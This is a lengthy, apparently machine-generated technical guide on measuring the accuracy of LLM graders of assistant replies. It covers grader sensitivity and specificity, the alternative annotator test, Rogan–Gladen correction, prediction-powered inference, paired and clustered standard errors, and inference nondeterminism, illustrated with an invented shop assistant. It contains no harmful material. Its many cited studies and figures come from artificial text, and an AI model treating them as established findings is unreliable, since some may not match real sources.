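On the internal set, three of the five graders were nearly useless for finding wrong answers. The faithfulness grader agreed with people 72% of the time, but it passed 11 of the 14 wrong answers in that set and all eight in HotpotQA, because it checked whether the source text supported an answer, not whether the answer was correct. A negative J means a grader passed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

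RAGAS correctness did far better on HotpotQA than on Verint's own material, so a good result on a public test set is weak evidence that a grader will work on a company's own questions. On HotpotQA, RAGAS correctness had a slightly higher J than Verint's reference-only grader but a lower kappa. J gives right and wrong answers equal weight, whereas kappa depends on how common each is. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 58 to 8, and RAGAS correctness rejected many of the right ones, which lowered its kappa more than its J.

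The choice of grader affected Verint's decision about which model to buy. With its best grader, the company estimated that Qwen3-32B was between 4 and 16 percentage points more accurate on the internal set than the model it had to replace. With RAGAS correctness, the estimate ranged from about 1 point worse to 2 points better, which was too inconclusive to support a choice.

Casey and colleagues report that the best grader passed 38% of the wrong internal answers. It passed 5 of 14, or 36%, but their method adds one to each count, giving (5 + 1)/(14 + 2). The reference-only grader's printed counts match its reported rates under this method, but its table has 56 internal answers, 16 of them wrong, while the other four tables each have 54, with 14 wrong. A discrepancy of two answers would not close the gap between the best grader and the next, though the margin is not wide in so small a set.

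### Strict graders and lenient graders

Verint's graders passed many wrong answers, but graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o graded the answers against the agency's official replies. The researchers compared the grades it gave its own answers with grades given by people.

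| | Grader passed | Grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| People marked right | 61.2% | 10.8% |
| People marked wrong | 0.9% | 27.1% |

The agreement was 88.3%, a little higher than Verint's. Here, though, the grader failed 15% of the right answers and passed only 3% of the wrong ones. People marked 72% of the answers right, but the grader passed only 62%, even though it was grading its own answers. Many of the official replies were short, and the grader tended to reject answers that gave more detail.

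*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a Canadian university that explains how students can postpone an exam, a task much like answering questions about a returns policy. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 was more lenient on correctness, giving an average of 1.442 compared with 1.240 from the people. It gave the same score as the people's consensus on only 18 of the 43 answers, and weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement, was 0.144. The averages were almost equal on whether the university's documents supported the answer, and kappa was 0.400.

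The researchers repeated the comparison with a better version of the assistant. It used the same language model, but at full numerical precision and on a different hosting service, whereas the original used a compressed copy to save money. People's average score for correctness rose from 1.240 to 1.434, while the grader's rose only from 1.442 to about 1.48. The grader missed most of the improvement because it had been more lenient with the worse version. Kappa rose to 0.463. With only 43 questions, both kappas are imprecise, but the result suggests that a model grader may understate how much worse a cheaper version is.

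Two graders can agree with people about equally often and still err in opposite directions. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, DeepSeek agreed with a human marker on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the person accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the person rejected. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the scores of the models under test by 4 to 15 points. Readers therefore can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether an assistant's score is too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a company can correct the score using the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

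### Repeatable graders can be wrong

Getting the same verdicts from a grader twice doesn't prove that they are accurate, because a grader can repeat its mistakes. If the shop's grader counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, it will fail the same correct drafts every time. A grader that passes every draft is also perfectly consistent. Running a grader twice on the same drafts is much cheaper than paying people to mark them, and a company may be tempted to treat consistent verdicts as proof of accuracy.

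*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured repeatability and accuracy separately. Nine people scored 300 answers on a scale of 0 to 100, and two small, locally run models each scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
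| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

LLaMA was more consistent than the other model but less accurate. Its scores had a correlation with people's of 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics. Disagreement among the people can't explain these results, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The two models' scores also correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with people's, so adding a second grader of this kind would have made the grading look more reliable than it was.

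Both graders are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the answers came from GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. A current grader would probably do much better on a returns policy. But with any grader, repeating a test measures only the random part of its error, and a company needs human marks to measure the rest.

### People disagree too

Errors in human marks can make a good grader look bad. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 drafts are right and 100 are wrong, and that a single marker mislabels 5% of each. The marker will label 140 drafts "wrong", of which 95 are wrong and 45 are right. A perfect grader would fail only the 95, so its measured specificity would be 68%. Right drafts are so common that even a low error rate on them adds many right drafts to those labelled "wrong".

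A second marker removes most of this problem. If the two make mistakes independently, they will both mislabel about 2 in 900 right drafts, and they can resolve most of their other mistakes by discussing the drafts they disagree on. Their mistakes won't always be independent, since two colleagues may have learned the same outdated rule from the same manager. Someone should therefore check the final marks on the drafts where the grader and the people disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, so that the check doesn't favor either set of marks.

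Agreement between people also shows how much agreement to expect from the grader. In *SLR-Eval*, the kappa was 0.74 between a model and a reviewer and 0.75 between the two reviewers, so rejecting that grader for failing to reach 0.90 would make little sense. On the 763 criteria where both reviewers gave the same mark, the majority of nine model verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time, so much of the model's disagreement with reviewers was over criteria the reviewers also disagreed on.

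Disagreement among people doesn't explain the low agreement of the university's grader. The three people there gave identical correctness scores to only 56% of the answers, but the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.60, far above the grader's 0.144.

### The alternative annotator test

If people disagree, a company may care less about whether its grader is perfect than about whether it could replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, in the shop's case drafts.

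Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla mark 100 of the shop's drafts. The test first sets Anna aside and compares her with the grader, using Ben's and Carla's marks as the standard. On each draft, the grader scores a point if it agrees with at least as many of the other two as Anna does. Anna scores a point if she agrees with at least as many as the grader does, so both score when they tie. Let *ρ*(grader) and *ρ*(Anna) be the shares of drafts on which each scores a point. The grader wins against Anna if a significance test supports

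*ρ*(grader) > *ρ*(Anna) − *ε*,

where *ε* is an allowance for the grader's lower cost. The test then does the same for Ben and Carla, with a correction for making several comparisons. The share of people against whom the grader wins is the winning rate, *ω*. If *ω* is at least 0.5, the grader passes.

Say the grader and Anna tie on 80 drafts, Anna does better on 12 and the grader does better on 8. Then *ρ*(grader) is 0.88 and *ρ*(Anna) is 0.92. With *ε* at 0.15, the test statistic is

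(0.92 − 0.88 − 0.15) / 0.045 ≈ −2.5,

where 0.045 is the standard error of the difference. This is a significant win for the grader, although Anna agreed with her colleagues more often. A pass therefore means that the grader is good enough to justify the saving, and it may still be somewhat worse than the people.

The basic test can also approve a grader that catches no wrong drafts if nearly all the drafts are right. Suppose 95 of the 100 are right, all three people mark every draft correctly, and the grader passes everything. The grader ties with each person on 95 drafts and loses on five, so its *ρ* is 0.95 against 1.00, well within the allowance. It would beat all three people and reach *ω* = 1. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version of the test for sets where one label is much more common than the others, and the shop should use that or include many more wrong drafts.

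Calderon and colleagues tried six models, such as GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test with some form of prompt on nine of them, but the results depend heavily on the task. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the grading of German law exams, where people disagree a great deal. Three reviewers independently scored each solution out of 100, and their highest and lowest scores were 23.9 points apart on average.

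Of the six model graders tested, only GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.7 passed with *ω* at 0.60 on solutions written by people, some with AI help. On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate dropped to 0.00, and its correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.64, compared with 0.76 on the human-written solutions. The winning rate fell for all six graders, including those from developers whose models had written some of the best solutions, so favouritism towards a grader's own model family is an unlikely cause.

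The evidence for the drop is suggestive at best. There were only five reviewers, each with 7 to 21 solutions to compare, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Only 15 of the 45 solutions were model-written, and a smaller sample makes a significant win harder to get even if the grader is just as accurate. Still, many support teams already have staff replies that a supervisor has marked for quality, and the result is a good reason to be careful about testing a grader on them. A grader that does well on those replies may do worse on the assistant's drafts, which are what it will have to mark.

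The original test requires the same people to mark every item, which is awkward for a support team that works in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It still needs at least three human marks per item, but different people can mark different items. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human marks each, replaces one of the three with the grader's, and measures how much disagreement changes. By default, the grader passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

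Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of several prompting techniques for each combination. However, trying several techniques also gives a grader more chances to pass by luck. The researchers advise against using the test when people barely agree among themselves (below 0.2 on a scale like kappa's), because the grader then has too little shared judgment to match.

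### How many drafts to mark

Calderon's 50 to 100 items and the roughly 100 that Omar and colleagues found often sufficient are enough to decide whether a grader can replace a person. Measuring its specificity precisely takes more, because only the wrong drafts count towards it. If *s* is the specificity and *n* the number of wrong drafts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*).

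For a specificity of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 21 percentage points with 14 wrong drafts, 11 points with 50 and 8 points with 100. Verint had only 14 wrong answers in its internal test set, so the 90% interval for the share of them that its best grader passed ran from 19% to 58%. The company had also marked 25 answers from a third test set, SQuAD, but had to drop it because too few were wrong.

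The better the assistant, the fewer wrong drafts there are to test the grader on. The shop's assistant gets about 93.5% of real messages right, so a random sample of 200 drafts would contain about 13 wrong ones. The shop therefore has to oversample wrong drafts. Its test with 100 cases from each of four groups helps, because it produced 64 wrong drafts among 400, compared with about 26 expected in a random 400. The shop could also plant errors, such as changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a good draft, but these may be easier to spot than real errors, so it should report the grader's results on them separately.

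Another way is to mark more of the drafts that the grader fails, since many of those will be wrong. The shop then has to weight the results, or they will be badly misleading. Suppose the grader passes 900 drafts and fails 100. If people mark all the failed drafts and a random 150 of the passed ones, each passed draft they mark should count as six.

| | Marked by people | Weighted to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
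| Right, passed | 147 | 882 |
| Right, failed | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, passed | 3 | 18 |
| Wrong, failed | 60 | 60 |

Weighting the counts lowers the specificity from 95% (60/63) to 77% (60/78) and raises the sensitivity from 79% to 96%. The weighted specificity is still imprecise, because the estimate that the grader passed 18 wrong drafts is based on only three that people found. Marking more of the passed drafts would improve the precision most.

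*Damage Predicts Recovery* used a similar design with two graders, which disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers marked all 252, plus 252 of the answers on which the graders agreed, and weighted the two groups by their real frequency. The published rates imply that both graders were wrong on about 6% of the answers they agreed on. Marking only the disputed answers would have missed all of these errors.

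If people have little time for marking, they should mark more of the kinds of draft on which the grader is hardest to predict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study is more efficient when it collects more human ratings on those kinds of item. At the shop, the grader will probably be reliable on return dates and less reliable on whether a vague sentence promises a refund to a sister's card, so more of the marking should go to the second kind of draft.

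*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends that if the squared correlation between the grader's marks and people's is below 0.2, testers should either use the human marks alone or improve the grader and test it again on new drafts. By this rule, only the best of Verint's five graders, at 0.36, would have been worth using on the internal set. The reference-only grader reached 0.16, and the three from RAGAS were close to zero.

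### When to repeat the test

Each new grader needs testing, but the test may be able to reuse existing human marks. Verint's people marked each answer once, and the company could reuse those marks for all five graders. The shop can also reuse its human marks when it changes the grader's model or instructions, as long as nobody has used the marked drafts to tune the new instructions. The test needs rerunning even after an update to the same model, since Sunkavalli found that model changes could shift marks substantially.

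A new version of the assistant needs new human marks, because it may make different mistakes. Casey and colleagues assumed that a grader's error rates were the same for every model they compared, which they thought reasonable because the grader had reference answers. The university's grader had a system prompt with example scores and the assistant's source passages, but its agreement with people still changed considerably between two versions of one assistant. The shop could start by marking 50 new drafts, including as many wrong ones as it can find, and mark more if the grader's errors look different from before.

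People also need to mark new drafts when the policy or customers' questions change. If the shop cuts its returns period to 14 days, a grader that handled the old rule well may keep passing drafts that say 30. If the shop starts to sell furniture, customers will ask about collection and assembly, and the existing calibration set won't show how well the grader marks replies to those questions.

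## Correcting the score for the grader's errors

A grader's pass rate reflects both the assistant's mistakes and the grader's own. A company that has measured its grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct for the grader's mistakes and estimate how many drafts are right.

### From pass rate to accuracy

Let *θ* be the assistant's true accuracy, the share of its drafts that are right, and let *p* be the share that the grader passes. The passed drafts are the right ones that the grader accepted and the wrong ones that it missed, so

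*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for which *p* = 0.3 + 0.6*θ*.

| True accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The raw score overstates the accuracy of assistants that are right less than 75% of the time, because they write so many wrong drafts that the grader's mistaken passes outnumber its mistaken failures. The reverse is true above 75%. The score also shrinks differences in accuracy. A 10-point improvement raises the pass rate by only 6 points, because the slope of the line is Youden's J, here 0.6.

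Solving the equation for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With a pass rate of 84%, it gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%. It corrects the overall pass rate but doesn't identify which drafts the grader misjudged.

Dividing by a small J magnifies any change in the pass rate. The RAGAS correctness grader had a J of 0.06 on Verint's internal questions, so a change of one point in its pass rate would move the corrected score by about 16 points. The formula can also give an impossible accuracy above 100%, which happens whenever the pass rate is higher than the measured sensitivity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the formula to 35 scores of graders that chose between two answers, and 30 of the corrected scores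 exceeded 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The formula wasn't designed for these scores, which measured the graders' own accuracy, but a company that gets a corrected score above 100% should also suspect that its measured error rates don't fit its data.

### The confidence interval and the labels it needs

The corrected score is uncertain because the company has graded only some drafts and has only estimated the grader's error rates. Write *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity. Let *n* be the number of drafts the grader marked, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the numbers of right and wrong drafts in the calibration set. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

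[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / J²,

and the 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. The first term is the luck of which messages were in the test, and more graded drafts reduce it at little cost. The second comes from the uncertain specificity, which matters most if many drafts are wrong. The third comes from the uncertain sensitivity, which matters most if many are right. Dividing by J² magnifies all of them.

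Suppose the invented shop's grader passes 87.5% of 2,000 drafts. In a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong drafts, it passed 95 of the right ones and failed 80 of the wrong ones, so J is 0.75 and the corrected accuracy is 90%. The interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Estimating sensitivity contributes 84% of the variance, the 2,000 drafts contribute 12%, and estimating specificity contributes less than 4%. For small samples, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends an adjusted interval. It adds one success and one failure to each calibration count and about two of each to the test count, and it shifts the centre a little. The adjusted interval here is 85% to 97%.

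The paper's simulations used 1,000 graded drafts and 200 human labels. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except when the true accuracy was near the value at which the grader's two kinds of error cancel out.

The same formula gives the number of human labels needed for a given margin. The figures below, rounded to the nearest ten, are for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, a margin of 5 points either way, and an unlimited supply of drafts marked by the grader.

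| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | Labels, half right and half wrong drafts | Labels, drafts drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 640 | 440 |
| 95% and 80% | 220 | 160 |
| 95% and 95% | 150 | 90 |
| No grader, people only | – | 140 |

Oversampling wrong drafts is the best way to find out how many of them a grader misses, but it wastes labels if the aim is to correct a good assistant's overall score. That correction depends most on the grader's sensitivity, the share of right drafts it passes. A random sample measures sensitivity better because most of its drafts are right.

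The last row shows that, with the first two graders, the shop would get a more precise score by having people mark 140 random drafts and ignoring the grader. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 93% for the corrected score to be more precise than human marks alone for this assistant. Even for an assistant that is right half the time, both must exceed 85%. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven graders was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test, AlpacaEval.

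### Verint's estimate, calculated two ways

Verint's best grader passed 81.9% of the answers that Qwen3-32B, the model it chose, gave on the internal question set. From this, Casey and colleagues estimate that 60.8% of the answers were truly correct. With the same error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 84%. (This figure and the recalculations below use the paper's published numbers but do not appear in it.)

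Both methods start from a sensitivity of 90.5% and assume that the grader passes 37.5% of wrong answers. They differ in what they assume before seeing the grader's verdict. The paper uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that each answer is correct. If *π* is the probability before the verdict, the probability for an answer that the grader passed is

0.905*π* / (0.905*π* + 0.375(1 − *π*)).

The paper sets *π* to 0.5 for every answer. A passed answer then has a 70.7% probability of being correct and a failed one 13.2%, and the average is

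0.819 × 0.707 + 0.181 × 0.132 = 60.3%.

The paper's 60.8% is slightly different because it averages over many plausible error rates.

Starting every answer at a 50% chance of being right pulls the score towards 50%. Even a model whose answers all passed would score only about 71%. The 50% assumption is also too low for the calibration set, where people judged 40 of the 54 internal answers (74%) to be right. Putting the 60.3% back into the formula as *π* raises the average to 68%, and using 68% gives 73%. Further rounds settle at the Rogan–Gladen figure of 84%, where the assumed and resulting accuracy are the same.

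The 84% estimate is very uncertain. The published percentages fit 68 passes among 83 graded answers, although the paper describes an internal set of 51 questions. With 83 answers and the calibration counts of 40 right and 14 wrong, the adjusted 95% interval runs from 58% to 100%. Using the raw counts for the error rates, without adding one to each, lowers the estimate to 81%.

An interval that wide contains both 61% and 84%. It supports the claim that the model was right more often than not, but it can't show whether a third of the answers were wrong or almost none were. The paper's own 90% interval, from 53.3% to 69.6%, looks much more precise only because it treats the 50% starting point as if it were known.

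Verint's choice of model is the same under either method, because both give a higher estimate to a model with a higher pass rate. But each point of difference in pass rate becomes about 0.6 points by the paper's method and 1.9 by Rogan–Gladen. If the grader made errors at the same rate on both models' answers, the paper probably understated how much better the new model was.

### Prediction-powered inference

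Rogan–Gladen uses human marks only to learn about the grader. If people marked a random sample of drafts, their marks also show directly how often the assistant was right. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed a version that adjusts itself to the quality of the grader:

estimate = share people marked right + *λ* × (grader's pass rate on the other drafts − its pass rate on the drafts people marked).

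Suppose people mark 200 random drafts at the shop and find 178 right, or 89%. The grader passed 85% of those 200 and 87.5% of the other 2,000. By the grader's marks, the 200 were a slightly unlucky draw, so the estimate should go up. The weight *λ* sets how far. At 0, the shop ignores the grader, and at 1 it uses the original PPI method and adds the full 2.5 points. PPI++ chooses the *λ* with the smallest variance. If *m* is the number of drafts that people marked and *n* the number that only the grader marked, this is approximately

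*λ* = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *θ*(1 − *θ*)J / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

With the shop's grader, *λ* is about 0.56, and the estimate is 89% + 0.56 × 2.5 = 90.4%. If a grader's J is near zero, *λ* is also near zero, so a bad grader barely affects the estimate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would magnify every error.

If the true accuracy is 90%, each method would give the shop these margins from the same 200 random human marks and 2,000 other graded drafts.

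| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.9 points |
| Human marks alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples PPI always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. It also proved that no other standard method can beat a well-tuned PPI++ for right-or-wrong marks. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

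They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of each set (41 to 49 votes) as human labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The usual formula gives a width of 24 to 26 points for that many votes alone, so these graders, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

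Angelopoulos and colleagues' result that PPI++ is essentially never worse than human labels alone applies to large samples. For small samples, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out the exact error and finds that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the grader's marks and people's marks exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half. The shop's grader has 0.46, which makes the shop's 200 human labels worth about 345. *The RAT* (2026) added GPT-4o-mini's marks to 200 human-marked samples and concluded that, because this weak grader gave so many false passes, even a large number of its marks couldn't replace a modest amount of human marking.

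PPI++ requires the human-marked drafts to come from the same population as the rest. The shop's set of 100 cases from each of four groups would not meet this condition unless the shop weighted the cases. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the grader's error rates be the same in the calibration set as in the drafts being scored, so the set could be old or deliberately unbalanced.

### One calibration set for two assistants

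Marking new drafts for every version of an assistant is expensive, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes a case for reusing old marks. It assumes that the grader passes a fixed share of right drafts and a fixed share of wrong ones, whatever the mix of the two. In a simulation, true accuracy in the test set stayed at 50% while accuracy in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections became biased.

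The assumption can fail if the grader reacts to something besides correctness. Suppose the shop's old version is right 90% of the time and its new version 92%, but the new one writes longer drafts. The grader passes 95% of the old version's correct drafts but only 90% of the new version's, and it fails 80% of the wrong drafts from each. The pass rates are then 87.5% for the old version and 84.4% for the new one. If the shop corrects both with the old version's error rates, it gets 90% and 85.9%, so the new version appears about four points worse when it is actually two points better.

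*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such reversals in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test. Two graders read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the graders' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

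| Subject and grader | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J | True lead | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | +0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | +0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
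| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |

In biology, Gemma was nearly five points better, but both estimates put it far behind with an interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers and only 75% of Gemma's. If A is the assistant with no calibration marks of its own and B is the one that supplied them, the bias in A's score is

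[ *θ*(A) × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − *θ*(A)) × (specificity on A − specificity on B) ] / J(B).

For Gemma in biology this comes to about −46 points, which explains most of the actual error of −52.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each assistant and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, sharing the calibration set can't be justified. Sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In the maths results, both intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the true lead was almost nil. Sensitivity and specificity also need comparing separately, because a fall in one and an equal rise in the other leave J unchanged.

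The shop would need about 430 drafts from each version that humans had marked right to have an 80% chance of detecting that the grader's sensitivity had fallen from 95% to 90%. With that many human marks, it would hardly need the grader to compare the versions.

Separate calibration sets removed the confident wrong answers, but with Rogan–Gladen the intervals in biology became about 100 points wide. PPI++, with separate human marks but no more of them in total, came within about a point of the true value in maths. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. The interval just excluded the true lead with Mistral Large as the grader and just included it with Gemma 4 31B. Both graders' estimates relied on the same human-marked questions, so an unlucky draw of questions may explain much of the overestimate.

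A grader with reference answers is probably more consistent across assistants than Fiedler's graders, which had none. The Canadian university's grader, which had source passages, is a reason not to assume this. Reuse is reasonable when the assistant stays the same and only its success rate changes, for example because questions are harder in December than in March. When the assistant changes and needs new human marks, PPI++ is the better way to use them.

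### Two versions on the same cases

Both versions should reply to the same test cases, because some cases are hard for any assistant and comparing case by case removes that variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on each case, not from the two averages.

Suppose people mark both versions' drafts on 400 of the shop's cases. The old version gets 360 right and the new one 372, a lead of 3 percentage points. Both are right on 350 cases, only the new one on 22, and only the old one on 10. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so the new version could be worse. The same paired calculation used for simulated and real customers gives an interval from 0.2 to 5.8 points.

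The advantage depends on how far the versions agree about which cases are hard. In terms of the separate standard errors, the paired one is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation),

and the correlation between the shop's two sets of marks is about 0.5.

Miller also gives a formula for planning the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, with one draft per case, the number of cases is about

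7.85 × (variance of the difference on one case) / *d*².

With the shop's variance of 0.079, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 690 cases, so the shop was somewhat lucky to find it with 400. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,200 cases. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to three or more versions.

If the grader, rather than people, had marked these drafts, the interval would account only for chance in which cases were sampled. Assuming equal error rates on both versions and a J of 0.75, the shop would have to divide the 3-point gap in pass rates by J, giving 4 points. The margin of error would grow by at least the same factor, and by more once the uncertainty in J is included. To account for all the sources of uncertainty together, Fiedler used the bootstrap, which recalculates the result thousands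 of times on random resamples of the data. Each resample has to keep both versions' drafts on a case together.

### Repeated drafts and related cases

Running each case several times adds less information than the number of drafts suggests. If the assistant misreads the rule on opened software, it will probably misread it in all five drafts of that case. A standard error calculated as if the five drafts were independent will be too small.

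Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between results in the same group. For groups of equal size *k*, where any two results in a group have correlation *r*, it multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose the shop's assistant is right 90% of the time and the correlation between drafts of one case is 0.6.

| Test | 95% margin |
|---|---|
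| 100 cases, one draft each | ±5.9 points |
| 100 cases, five drafts each | ±4.8 points |
| 500 different cases, one draft each | ±2.6 points |

Counting the repeated drafts as 500 independent results would wrongly give the test in the middle row the ±2.6 points from the last row. Repetition averages out the randomness in the assistant's replies to each case, but it doesn't reduce the chance variation from which cases the shop chose. If the shop repeats cases, the simplest correct method is to average the drafts for each case, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

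Related cases cause the same problem. The shop's set might include one question in five wordings, 20 return requests from one template, or several messages from one customer about one parcel. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the ordinary one on a maths test with the same questions in ten languages. Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small.

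Miller advises against making the scores steadier by turning down the randomness with which the model chooses its words, because the test would then measure an assistant that customers won't be using. It can also make the score less precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across them. With no randomness, it gets the same half of the questions right every time. The variance between questions triples, and repeating the same questions can't reduce it.

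## Measuring whether the same question gets the same answer

Repeating a test case adds little precision to the average score, but it is the only way to tell whether the assistant handles that case the same way every time. "The same question" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

| Test | What changes | Example of a failure at the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Same message again | Nothing | One draft accepts a sealed program and the next refuses it |
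| Same request in other words | The customer's wording | "Can I send it back?" gets a yes, and "I'd like to return this" gets a no |
| Same case, different customer | Name, writing style or anything else the rules ignore | Two parcels arrived on the same day, but the two customers get different deadlines |

The help pages, the account data and the date used as "today" have to stay fixed in all three. Otherwise a difference between two drafts may come from the document search or the date.

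### Why drafts vary

Most variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, but drafts for the same message usually still vary.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, explains why the same message can get different replies. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server splits up the sums inside the model. The same message can therefore get slightly different word probabilities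 at a busy moment than at a quiet one. If two words are nearly tied, the model may pick the other one and continue the reply from there.

He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When He changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

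LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. A company that rents a model depends on the provider to apply it. Batch size isn't the only cause of varying replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also changed replies, especially from reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

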